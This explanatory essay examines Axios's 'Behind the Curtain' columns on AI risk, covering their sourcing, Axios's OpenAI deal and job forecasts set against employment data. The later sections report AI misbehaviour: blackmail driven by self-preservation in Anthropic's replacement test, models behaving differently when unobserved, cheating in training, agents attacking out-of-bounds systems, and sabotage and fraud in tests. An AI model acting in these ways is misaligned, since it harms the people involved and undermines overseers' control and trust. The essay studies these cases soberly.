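# The Axios "Behind the Curtain" columns on AI risk, 2023–2026

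## What are the "Behind the Curtain" columns, and how are they made?

"Behind the Curtain" is a recurring column in Axios, an American online news company. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive, and Mike Allen, who writes the company's morning newsletter, produce it. They cover politics and business as well as technology, but since November 2023 many of the columns have dealt with artificial intelligence, covering the office jobs it may replace, the chance that its makers lose control of it, and a federal government that VandeHei and Allen consider unready. Under the column of November 21, 2023, Axios printed a one-line note describing the method as "regular conversations" with White House and congressional leaders, chief executives and top technologists.

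The AI columns are therefore mostly testimony. They are good evidence of what powerful people tell two well-connected journalists, but much weaker evidence that those people are right. VandeHei and Allen opened *Behind the Curtain: When reality shouts* (2026) by conceding that people in business and power usually seem "slightly full of it", but still asked readers to believe the AI leaders.

### The authors and their readers

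VandeHei and Allen's partnership dates to 2006, when VandeHei and John Harris left the Washington Post to found Politico with Allen and the media owner Robert Allbritton. They bet that the internet would reward faster, more insider political reporting. Issie Lapowsky tells this history in *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026), a profile for the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). At Politico, Allen wrote Playbook, a daily email so widely read in government that the New York Times Magazine put him on its cover in 2010 as "The Man the White House Wakes Up To". VandeHei and Allen left in 2016 and started Axios with Roy Schwartz. Cox Enterprises bought the company in 2022 for $525 million, with the founders and staff keeping about 30 percent.

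Axios AM, Allen's morning newsletter, is Playbook's successor and often carries "Behind the Curtain" as its first item. Good audience figures are scarce. In November 2017, Axios reported 200,000 subscribers across all 11 of its newsletters and an average open rate of 52 percent. Axios later bundled AM with two other daily newsletters under one sign-up, according to Digiday's *A Q&A with Axios' Sara Kehaulani Goo on bundling newsletters*, so even a current subscriber count would only roughly indicate how many people read AM.

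Who reads the column probably matters more than how many people do. In an Axios piece looking back on the business, VandeHei and Allen wrote that Politico made its money from "the intense readership of political professionals", and they grouped Axios with it. VandeHei has since sought more senior readers. Roush (2026), in *Axios CEO VandeHei launches CEO newsletter*, reported that he had started Axios C-Suite, a Saturday newsletter with what he called "a heavy bent toward AI", for a select list of executives. Many of the column's sources are thus also its intended readers.

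### The AI terms the columns rely on

Most of the AI discussed in the columns is some form of large language model (LLM). Developers start with a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, feed it vast amounts of text, and change the numbers until the program gets good at predicting which fragment of text comes next. Further training then makes it follow instructions. Nobody writes the resulting behavior line by line. "Instead, you're sort of growing it," Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told the columnists in *Behind the Curtain: AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026).

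An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Usually, software gives a language model access to tools such as a web browser or a code editor, carries out the action the model selects, feeds back the result, and repeats. In their May 2025 column "White-collar bloodbath" (Axios, 2025), VandeHei and Allen describe agents as AI that can do the work of humans "instantly, indefinitely and exponentially cheaper". This description promotes agents more than it defines them, since a system that fails half its tasks can still be an agent.

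Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human-level ability across most mental work, while superintelligence means AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all of it. The columnists have not kept the two distinct. In November 2023 they described AGI as the kind of AI "that could outthink our species", which is superintelligence. In September 2026 they described AGI as having "human-like power". The later column also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought the company's new GPT-6 Astra model could qualify as AGI, which is a large claim under the 2026 description and would be a much larger one under the 2023 description.

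### How Smart Brevity arranges a column

Axios calls its house style Smart Brevity. It uses short bulleted items under fixed labels such as "Why it matters", with a word count and reading time at the top of each newsletter. For example, Axios (2026) ran the column on Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as the first item of a 1,945-word Axios AM on April 6, 2026, under the headline "Sam's superintelligence New Deal".

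The main claim comes right after "Why it matters", where VandeHei and Allen report that Altman told them superintelligence is so close and so disruptive that America needs a new social contract. Because they paraphrase him, a reader cannot tell whether a phrase like "so mind-bending" is Altman's or theirs. Under "The big picture", they repeat their earlier reporting that top officials and executives fear a world-shaking cyberattack within the year. That alarming wording came from the columnists and their earlier sources. Altman responded, "I think that's totally possible," and added that he expected significant cyber threats in the next year.

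The column then lists six policy ideas from an OpenAI document. The authors wait until after these, under "Between the lines", to acknowledge that Altman "has every reason to hype the technology" in order to raise money at higher valuations. The next sentence begins with "But" and turns to how well funded and how capable OpenAI's models are. To their credit, they also call the document "as much corporate strategy as policy paper". Under "The bottom line", they partly retract this by writing that "the admission alone is historic", whether one believes in Altman's altruism or sees a strategy.

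Axios discloses its commercial agreement with OpenAI in brackets at the very end, below the links to the video and the document. But the format is meant for people in a hurry, and a reader who stops after "Why it matters" learns Altman's claim without his motive or Axios's interest, which appear later.

### Interviews, documents and unnamed insiders

The Altman column draws on both an interview and a document, and most of the other AI columns also mix sources. It helps to consider each kind of access separately because outsiders can check some more fully than others.

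An on-the-record interview is the easiest to assess because the reader knows who is speaking and can guess why. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, gave the columnists one from his San Francisco office for the May 2025 column on jobs. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called them with three days left in the job, and Axios (2025) led the January 18 newsletter with his warning about AI and China. Both men wanted to get a message out. Amodei said he hoped to jar the government and other AI companies into preparing. Each had a large say in what his message was and when it appeared, though that does not make it false.

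When a column is based on a document, readers can compare it with the original. By the time VandeHei and Allen announced that Altman was publishing OpenAI's 13-page blueprint, they had picked out its "most provocative ideas" and interviewed him about it, so they presumably had it early. Sharing material this way gives the reporter an exclusive and gets the company prominent coverage on a day that suits it. On the eve of an Altman appearance at a Federal Reserve conference, for example, Axios was the first to publish OpenAI's figures on daily ChatGPT use, in an item outside the column.

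The column's use of unnamed insiders is its most distinctive feature and the hardest to check. Anonymity is sometimes clearly useful. The Sullivan column reports that Biden officials were much blunter on background (meaning that reporters may use the information but not the name) than in public. Those officials did worry about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but they said privately that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead, which a reader would not have learned from their speeches.

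Elsewhere the columns use unnamed sources mainly to support their claims. VandeHei and Allen wrote that Amodei was voicing a concern "other leading AI executives have told us privately", without saying how many executives or naming their companies. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (2026) reports that more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, from enthusiasts to fierce critics, were "unanimous" that cyberattacks would be constant and highly disruptive over the next 18 months. Unlike a survey, it has no list of respondents or fixed question, so readers can't tell how VandeHei and Allen chose these leaders or what exactly each one agreed to. Readers can at least challenge the sources it identifies, which are Horacio Rozanski, who runs Booz Allen, a contractor that sells cybersecurity services to the government, and a published estimate by the hedge fund Bridgewater.

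### What Axios has at stake

On January 15, 2025, Axios (2025) announced a three-year agreement with OpenAI, which would pay for new Axios newsletters in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. ChatGPT could use Axios journalism to answer questions, with attribution and links, and Axios could build its own tools on OpenAI's technology. Nieman Lab (2025) reported that OpenAI had never funded newsrooms directly before. It also noted that VandeHei had recently scorned the "welfare-state mentality" of publishers who begged OpenAI and Google for money.

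By August 2026, CJR reported, the arrangement had grown to cover the startup of thirteen newsletters and free credits for Axios staff to use OpenAI's tools, and it allowed OpenAI to train its models on Axios's free published coverage. Neither company would say how much money is involved, or whether the contract bars Axios from suing OpenAI. The timing is also awkward, because VandeHei began talking with Altman and others at AI companies about AI and the media in late 2023, when the first AI columns appeared. This overlap is not evidence that the talks shaped the columns.

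The standard disclosure covers this in mild terms. It mentions access to "part of Axios' story archives", help with launches in "several" cities, and "some AI tools", and ends by saying that Axios has editorial independence, but it does not mention training. Axios attached the same text to *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), a story from July. CJR found that Axios leaves the disclosure out of most coverage of OpenAI unless the story concerns media deals. The Altman column is an exception and includes it. The column of September 4, 2026 fits CJR's description. In it, VandeHei and Allen briefly report OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra the day before and quote two of the company's leaders on it, without any disclosure.

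VandeHei has also staked much of his company's future on AI. In a staff memo that Axios (2026) reprinted in April, he wrote that AI would help power a "moonshot" expansion, and that this work fell entirely outside the journalism. Axios managers must explain why AI will not do a job before they may hire a person for it, a rule directly relevant to the jobs forecast the column made famous. VandeHei told CJR that he had little time for "AI deniers". None of this is secret or corrupt, and his enthusiasm is sincere, but he has organized his company around the expectation that AI will be very powerful, so he is not a neutral judge of people who tell him it will be.

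### Does the access bend the coverage?

The worry about access predates the AI columns. In 2013 Erik Wemple, the Washington Post's media critic, alleged that Allen's Playbook gave advertisers favorable coverage; Allen declined to comment publicly. When Axios launched, CJR questioned what closeness to officials was worth under an administration that so often misled reporters. Applied to AI, the argument is roughly that the column depends on a small number of sources, one of whose companies also pays Axios. Those sources decide what to reveal and when, and they may stop talking to a columnist who treats them harshly.

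VandeHei replies that readers can judge for themselves. He told CJR that the OpenAI contract is "silent" on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted, and that "the market will set the relationship" between Axios and its audience. He can point to Axios's coverage of the allegations about ChatGPT's role in teenage suicides and of OpenAI's court fight with Elon Musk. Even the September column that carried no disclosure includes an episode unflattering to OpenAI, in which the company's agents, given a coding test, attacked an outside company's systems while aware that this was out of bounds.

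This is a decent answer to the charge that Axios goes easy on OpenAI, but a weaker answer to the worry that the columnists absorb the labs' view of how powerful AI is and will soon be. The columns' alarm does not count against that worry, because a frightening product is also an impressive one. VandeHei and Allen raise the point themselves in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (2026), noting that critics hear "fear-based marketing" in the warnings. They respond that the big labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on future models months ahead, so they are often warning about progress that outsiders cannot see. That is a real reason to listen to insiders, but it also means that readers cannot check their claims, and disclosure and named sources do not help much with that. They help when the reader knows who is talking and what that person stands to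 gain, as with Altman in April 2026, but hardly at all with 50 unnamed leaders.

### The main AI columns, 2023–2026

Judging by the title of the November 8 column, "What AI architects fear most (in 2024)" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2023), VandeHei and Allen relied from the beginning on the people who build AI. By 2026 they were also writing about the public's reaction to AI. The February 24 column compared AI to a politician heading for a landslide defeat (Axios, 2026), and the April 29 column, "We've been warned", listed six facts from the previous 60 days (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

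| Date | Title | Main source | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 8, 2023 | What AI architects fear most (in 2024) | AI builders | Dangers expected in 2024 |
| Nov 21, 2023 | Myth of AI restraint | Unnamed AI builders; Sen. Mark Warner | Why nobody will hold AI back |
| Jan 18, 2025 | A chilling, "catastrophic" warning | Jake Sullivan | The AI race with China |
| May 28, 2025 | White-collar bloodbath | Dario Amodei | Entry-level office jobs |
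| Feb 24, 2026 | AI's biggest threats | Public opinion | AI's unpopularity |
| Apr 6, 2026 | Sam's superintelligence New Deal | Sam Altman; OpenAI document | A new social contract |
| Apr 29, 2026 | We've been warned | Recent events | Rapid growth, secrecy, resentment |
| Sep 4, 2026 | AI creators race to understand their creations | Alex Mallen; statements by AI labs | How little the makers understand |
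| Sep 10, 2026 | The AI twilight zone | Public warnings by Anthropic researchers | Everyday use against insiders' fears |
| Nov 22, 2026 | AI 2027: The reckoning | More than 50 leaders, mostly unnamed | Cyberattacks and outages |
| Nov 24, 2026 | When reality shouts | "Hundreds" of conversations | A call to believe the warnings |

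## What did the columns predict about jobs, and what has happened since?

VandeHei and Allen published their two best-known predictions about jobs in the first half of 2025. They reported in January that a breakthrough in AI agents was weeks away, and in May that Dario Amodei thought AI could wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs. The January prediction is easier to check because its deadline has passed, while Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030.

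### The "super-agents" of January 2025

On January 19, 2025, the day before President Trump's inauguration, Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon* reported that a top company, "possibly OpenAI", would in the coming weeks announce a breakthrough that "unleashes Ph.D.-level super-agents to do complex human tasks". Unnamed sources in government and at AI companies said that progress was exceeding projections, and several OpenAI employees were telling friends they were "jazzed and spooked". The most checkable detail was that Sam Altman had scheduled a closed-door briefing for officials on January 30, though this didn't indicate what he would show them.

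To explain what super-agents might do, VandeHei and Allen imagined one building working payment software on request, another analyzing an investment using thousands of sources, and a third planning a company retreat down to the dinner booking.

The column included caveats. It called the AI world "full of hype", warned that agents would flop if customers could not trust them, and quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had just complained on social media about "vague AI hype". Right after the passage on hype, though, it said, "But sources say this coming advancement is significant", much as the later Altman column moved on from his motives.

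A day later Altman told his followers on X to cut their expectations by "100x", Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*. He was responding to rumors that OpenAI had already built AGI, so this was not a direct denial of the column. The press was skeptical anyway. In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) called the column "rather breathless" and pointed out that Altman himself had been hinting at the singularity less than three weeks earlier. In *Rumors Swirl That OpenAI Is About to Reveal a “PhD-Level” Human-Tier Intelligence*, Tangermann brought up Axios's new agreement with OpenAI and doubted that current models could even start on the payment software.

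OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025. It takes screenshots of a web page and clicks, scrolls and types, so a user can ask it to fill in a form or order groceries. OpenAI admitted in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that the tool had trouble with slideshows and calendars. Axios's own technology coverage was unenthusiastic. *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) described the demonstrations as "slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and order grocery deliveries".

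The second release came closer. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), dated February 2, announced an agent that searches the web in many steps and does in "tens of minutes" what would take a person many hours. An unnamed insider in the column had talked about "the ability to do deep research", so at least one source probably knew what was coming. The column was right about the timing and probably the company, and its investment example was roughly the right kind of task. But it greatly overstated the advance, because neither product was close to the "true replacement for human workers" that it said a breakthrough could bring.

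### Amodei's forecast and the columnists' additions

"A white-collar bloodbath" followed on May 28, 2025. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei told them that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. They paraphrased that forecast, but quoted him describing a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10 percent a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs".

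VandeHei and Allen never quote Amodei saying "bloodbath" or "job apocalypse". A CNN commentary reposted on Slashdot also treated "white-collar bloodbath" as Axios's framing. The two columnists also wrote, in their own voice, that AI could eliminate "tens of millions of jobs in a very short period of time". They said they had talked to "scores of CEOs", all of whom were working out how to replace people at scale.

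The column describes how this would happen in four stages, which it attributes to "Amodei and others". AI companies keep improving their models until they match or beat people at more and more tasks. The government says little, because it fears losing ground to China or alarming workers. Most Americans pay little attention. Then, "almost overnight", business leaders notice how much they could save. They stop creating new jobs, stop filling vacancies, and finally replace existing workers with agents.

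Most of the argument rests on that last stage. Government silence and public inattention might make mass unemployment worse, but they would not cause it. The column says that companies will switch to machines "the second" the technology works as well as people do, which ignores factors such as customers' preferences. Two days later, Axios' technology newsletter, *AI+* (2025), described two firms that had tried to replace workers with AI. Klarna, a payments company that had been eager to do so, was hiring more support workers because customers wanted the option of talking to a person. IBM had predicted in 2023 that AI would soon replace around 8,000 jobs, but two years later it had replaced a couple of hundred human-resources employees and was hiring more programmers and salespeople.

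### Did AI cause the layoffs in the column?

VandeHei and Allen wrote that the scenario "has begun" and listed three rounds of layoffs as signs that big, profitable companies were pulling back. Microsoft was laying off 6,000 people, about 3 percent of its workforce. Walmart was cutting 1,500 corporate jobs, and CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, was cutting 500, or 5 percent of its staff.

The column quotes only CrowdStrike as connecting its cuts to AI. The company cited "a market and technology inflection point, with AI reshaping every industry". The column gives no reason for the Microsoft layoffs, though it notes that many of the workers were engineers. It says Walmart was simplifying its operations "in anticipation of the big shift ahead", but those are the columnists' words, and they quote nobody from Walmart. So the column does not establish that AI caused the Microsoft or Walmart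 cuts.

Even CrowdStrike's statement is weak evidence, since companies have reasons to blame AI for job cuts. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any workforce reduction. She also said that AI is expensive and that layoffs can offset the cost. In that case, AI would cause job losses because of its cost, without doing the work of the people who left. The French Treasury also found that firms sometimes cite AI adoption to hide other reasons for layoffs.

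### How many people is 10–20 percent?

The American labor force is roughly 170 million people, so Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent unemployment would mean about 17 million to 34 million people out of work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, put the June 2026 rate at 4.2 percent, or about 7.1 million people. The number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 10 million to 27 million from that level to fall within Amodei's range.

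This also gives a rough check on whether the two parts of the forecast are consistent. If AI eliminated half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and everyone who lost one stayed unemployed, adding 10 million unemployed people would require about 20 million such jobs today. Adding 27 million would require about 54 million, nearly a third of the labor force. The upper end of the range therefore probably requires large losses among experienced workers too, or a deep recession.

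### What the 2026 data show

The most detailed American evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible the work is to automation by language models, and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

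For workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. If both start at 100, they end at 89 and 110. The first is 19 percent below the second, which is the study's headline figure. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the 11 percent fall is the better number to compare with Amodei's "half", though the categories don't match exactly.

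Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the sample grew about 6 percent, and it grew about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap for young workers comes mainly from firms hiring fewer of them, and there is little sign of more departures. This looks like the start of the column's last stage, in which companies stop creating and filling jobs, but not like the mass replacement the column predicted would follow.

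It is less clear that AI is responsible. When the first version of the study appeared, Google economists blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they control for exposure to rate increases or leave out technology firms. But they also found that the gap partly predates ChatGPT, shrinks when they account for education, and is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarize the results as "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates".

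Research from other countries is mixed:

- **France:** The French Treasury saw an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers that could be linked to AI, but cautioned that empirical studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.
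- **Canada:** Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study, compared occupations by their exposure to AI and found that employment generally grew regardless of it between November 2022 and December 2025. A later Statistics Canada study looked at youth hiring, and MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* gives its main finding in the headline. According to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, Canadian businesses have hired less overall since consumer language models came out, regardless of AI exposure, which is hard to explain if AI is the main cause.

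Bank of Canada researchers found a pattern closer to the American one. They estimated that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers had widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025, The Logic reported. The two groups lost or left their jobs at almost the same rate.

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023, only about 1,200 of them in October 2026 (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). The total is about 0.12 percent of the labor force, spread over three and a half years. CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026) explains that the count covers only layoffs that companies announced and publicly blamed on AI. It therefore misses jobs that companies left unfilled, and it includes cuts for which AI was just an excuse. Goldman also estimated that data-center construction employed 319,000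 more people than the normal trend (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Those jobs may disappear once the buildings are finished, and they are unlikely to help junior office workers such as paralegals.

None of this settles Amodei's forecast. The early end of his range, May 2026, passed with unemployment far below 10 percent, but "one to five years" leaves until May 2030. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap for young workers at 15 percent in July 2025, so it has been widening by about 4 points a year. At that pace it would reach around 35 percent by May 2030. Amodei expects AI's effects to speed up, so that projection can't refute his forecast, but they would have to speed up a lot for it to come true.

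Goldman's economists think layoffs may come later. They found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If that holds for AI, low unemployment during a period of growth is less reassuring.

### Objections and replies

Many economists expected a milder effect from the start. Axios summarized their argument in a newsletter two days after the column. They argued that forecasters had also predicted devastation from the personal computer and the internet, and it never came. VandeHei and Allen had already accepted that past technologies eventually created more jobs than they destroyed, but argued that AI could arrive faster and affect far more industries at once.

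Another dispute that spring showed how hard the evidence is to interpret. The Economist criticized a paper linking automation to job losses among translators, since translation jobs had grown 7 percent in a year. One of the paper's authors replied that there would have been about 28,000 more jobs without machine translation, according to Transformer's *AI unemployment discourse is heating up*. Both could be right, because an occupation can grow and still be smaller than it would have been without AI. Rising employment therefore does not show that AI has had no effect.

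Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, arguing that AI would change every job and eliminate some, but that "whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). He also accused Amodei of thinking that only Anthropic should build AI. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said this and said he stood by his concerns about entry-level jobs, but its statement did not address Huang's argument about hiring. That argument depends on demand. A firm may hire when its workers become more productive if customers want much more of what it sells, but may not if it only has a fixed amount of paperwork to process. Huang allowed for something like this a month later, when he said that AI would not cause mass job losses unless "the world runs out of ideas" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Jensen Huang says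 AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs*).

Critics also said that Amodei had an interest in making his product sound powerful. The CNN commentary on Slashdot called him "a salesman". He had already raised this objection himself in the interview and answered that skeptics should ask, "Well, what if they're right?" That possibility is a good reason to prepare, but it does not make the forecast more likely. Huang isn't a disinterested critic either, because he sells the chips that AI companies need.

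### How Amodei's own position changed

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI would "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs, where Axios had written "wipe out". A disrupted job may survive in a different form, so the difference is large. It is hard to know whether he had softened his view, because "wipe out" was the columnists' paraphrase. But in the same essay he also called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned that it could create a lasting underclass, according to Lichtenberg.

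Amodei's emphasis changed in May 2026. Appearing with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, he invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led to greater use of coal. Amodei suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10 percent and produce perhaps ten times as much. If demand then grows enough, employers will still need them. But he added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could still cause "big disruption" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). The same month, according to Axios, Altman said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong".

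Amodei returned to the darker view in June, arguing that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". In July his head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had not significantly affected the American labor market. McCrory found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with Anthropic's model, Claude, and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Lichtenberg reported that McCrory did agree that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had weakened. The two men disagree mostly about the future, and McCrory's data cannot rule out a later shock.

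### The remedies and the token tax

The May 2025 column ends with proposals that VandeHei and Allen drew from conversations with Anthropic and others. They wanted companies and government to warn the public, workers to learn how to use AI in their current jobs, and members of Congress to get better briefings. They also suggested debating retraining programs and ways to spread the wealth that AI creates. Most of these proposals would give people information, which would help a student choose a career but do little for someone whose occupation had already collapsed.

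Amodei's "token tax" is the most concrete proposal. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model processes. Perhaps 3 percent of the revenue a company earned each time someone used its model would go to the government for redistribution. Amodei acknowledged that the tax was against his own economic interest. VandeHei and Allen then added, without quoting him, that it could raise "trillions of dollars" if AI advances the way he expects.

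A 3 percent tax would need about $33 trillion of revenue to raise $1 trillion, more than the entire American economy produced in 2025. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $30 billion a year in April 2026, and 3 percent of that is $900 million. Raising $1 trillion a year would take about 1,100 companies of that size. Anthropic's contribution would come to about $53 a year for each of the 17 million people who would be unemployed at the low end of Amodei's range.

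The claim is less far-fetched if it means a total over many years. Raising $1 trillion over a decade would require average industry revenue of $3.3 trillion a year, about 110 times Anthropic's in April 2026. The industry might reach that if AI took over a large share of office work, but the column gives no time period or calculation. A 3 percent levy would barely slow the replacement of workers if agents are as cheap as described in the column. To support tens of millions of unemployed people in the years when they lost their jobs, the government would need a much higher rate or broader tax.

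## What do the columns say about superintelligence, and does the argument hold?

Readers can check at least part of the jobs forecast against payroll records. Nobody has comparable data on superintelligence, so readers have to judge the columns' claim that AI might destroy humanity by how good the argument is and how far they trust the people who make it.

The case developed over five columns. In "AI's doom or boom", from February 2024, VandeHei and Allen mostly collected warnings. Amodei saw a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI could destroy humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who spent ten years at Google, thought AI could control and obliterate us within our lifetimes. VandeHei and Allen also listed Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI scholar, although her "catastrophic risks" were misinformation, lost jobs, bias and invasions of privacy.

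In June 2025, "The scariest AI reality" and "What if they're right?" developed the warnings into an argument. In January 2026, VandeHei and Allen summarized a long essay by Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he had shown them before publication. The fifth column, about labs racing to understand their own models, was the lead item in Allen's Axios AM newsletter of September 4, 2026, *AI's black box*.

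### The argument of June 2025

VandeHei and Allen do not set out their reasoning in steps, but "What if they're right?" relies on five premises:

1. The companies that make large language models do not know why the models respond as they do.
2. To be worth trillions of dollars, the models must work independently on hard problems, in huge numbers and with little human oversight.
3. Models that think and act on their own could act against what people want.
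4. Nobody has a reliable way to detect this before release, or a foolproof switch to stop it afterwards.
5. Competition between companies, and with China, discourages everyone from holding back.

Good evidence shows that AI makers don't fully understand their models, that models sometimes act against their makers' instructions, and that the makers face competitive pressure. The claimed need for barely supervised agents is a business forecast. The claim that nobody could stop a rogue system is mostly conjecture about future models.

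### How much do the makers understand?

Engineers know how they built a model, what text they trained it on and the value of every number inside it. They usually cannot trace a particular answer through those billions of numbers to explain why the model gave it. VandeHei and Allen explain this fairly well in "The scariest AI reality", and they quote Altman admitting that "we certainly have not solved interpretability", meaning research that examines a model's internal workings to explain its behavior. They also asked ChatGPT why nobody can explain ChatGPT, which is an odd source for a column that warns that models make things up. Its answer is useful as evidence only because a person at OpenAI confirmed it.

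The companies reply that people need not fully understand a technology to trust it. They have a point, since doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked. But aspirin works the same way in a trial as at home, while a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal state to make it believe nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse.

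Researchers can also see more of what happens inside models than the June 2025 column suggests. According to Amodei, Anthropic can identify tens of millions of "features", patterns inside Claude that correspond to ideas people recognize, and can activate some of them to change what the model does. It can also follow some of the steps a model takes to work out the capital of the state containing Dallas. More recently, Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal states into readable text. In what they call a preliminary result, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a "lens" that shows which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The earlier lens averaged signals from many positions in a text, including some very noisy ones, and the new lens learns to discard most of the noisy signals.

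None of this is a full explanation, and two leading teams no longer make one their main aim. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind's team, announced a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific safety problems. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, toward work likely to help within 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

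So "don't know exactly why" is still true, and both the tools and the need for them have grown. The September 2026 column reflects this better than the earlier ones. Allen and VandeHei describe what interpretability teams look for and quote Evan Hubinger of Anthropic saying that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". Alignment is how far an AI system pursues the goals its makers intend.

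### The blackmail test

The columns' most vivid evidence that a model could act against people comes from a test in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Researchers told Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. They also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

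Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said its replacement was more capable and shared its values. It made the threat more often when the emails implied that the replacement had different values.

That 84 percent is the rate in a scenario that researchers designed to produce blackmail. Claude strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the researchers limited it to blackmailing the engineer or accepting replacement. Anthropic found that such extreme actions were otherwise rare and hard to elicit, and that the model nearly always described them openly. The company concluded that its concerns about the model's behavior did not "constitute a major new risk".

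In "The scariest AI reality", VandeHei and Allen say that the emails were fictional and that this was responsible safety testing. But they leave out the forced choice, the researchers' instruction that Claude think about its own goals, and its preference for pleading, and they write that Claude "went rogue and malicious". The instruction makes "rogue" misleading, and "malicious" assumes a motive that nobody had established. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), a news story from the previous month, said more plainly that Claude "attempted to blackmail the engineer" on multiple occasions.

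A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the test was to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (reposted in Willison, 2026). That aim is a good reason to check the details, but it doesn't make the result false. Anthropic later tested 16 models and found that the problem was not unique to its own (Willison, *Agentic Misalignment*).

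Some critics call such tests entrapment. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody notices until it is too late. He cites an experiment in real training environments in which Claude cheated despite instructions not to. Claude apparently decided that it must be a "bad person" and then behaved destructively in other ways.

VandeHei and Allen also wrote that "no one knows why" models threaten people. That was fair in June 2025, but Anthropic had a plausible explanation within a year. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, with very little practice using software tools. In the test, the model seems to have treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and fallen back on what it had learned about how AIs behave from existing text, including science fiction.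 It also misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. They reached their conclusion largely by changing the training data and measuring the effect, so developers can learn something about why a model acts as it does without being able to read its internals.

The fix is only partly reassuring. The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the test. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described new test cases in which frontier models, the most capable available, sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

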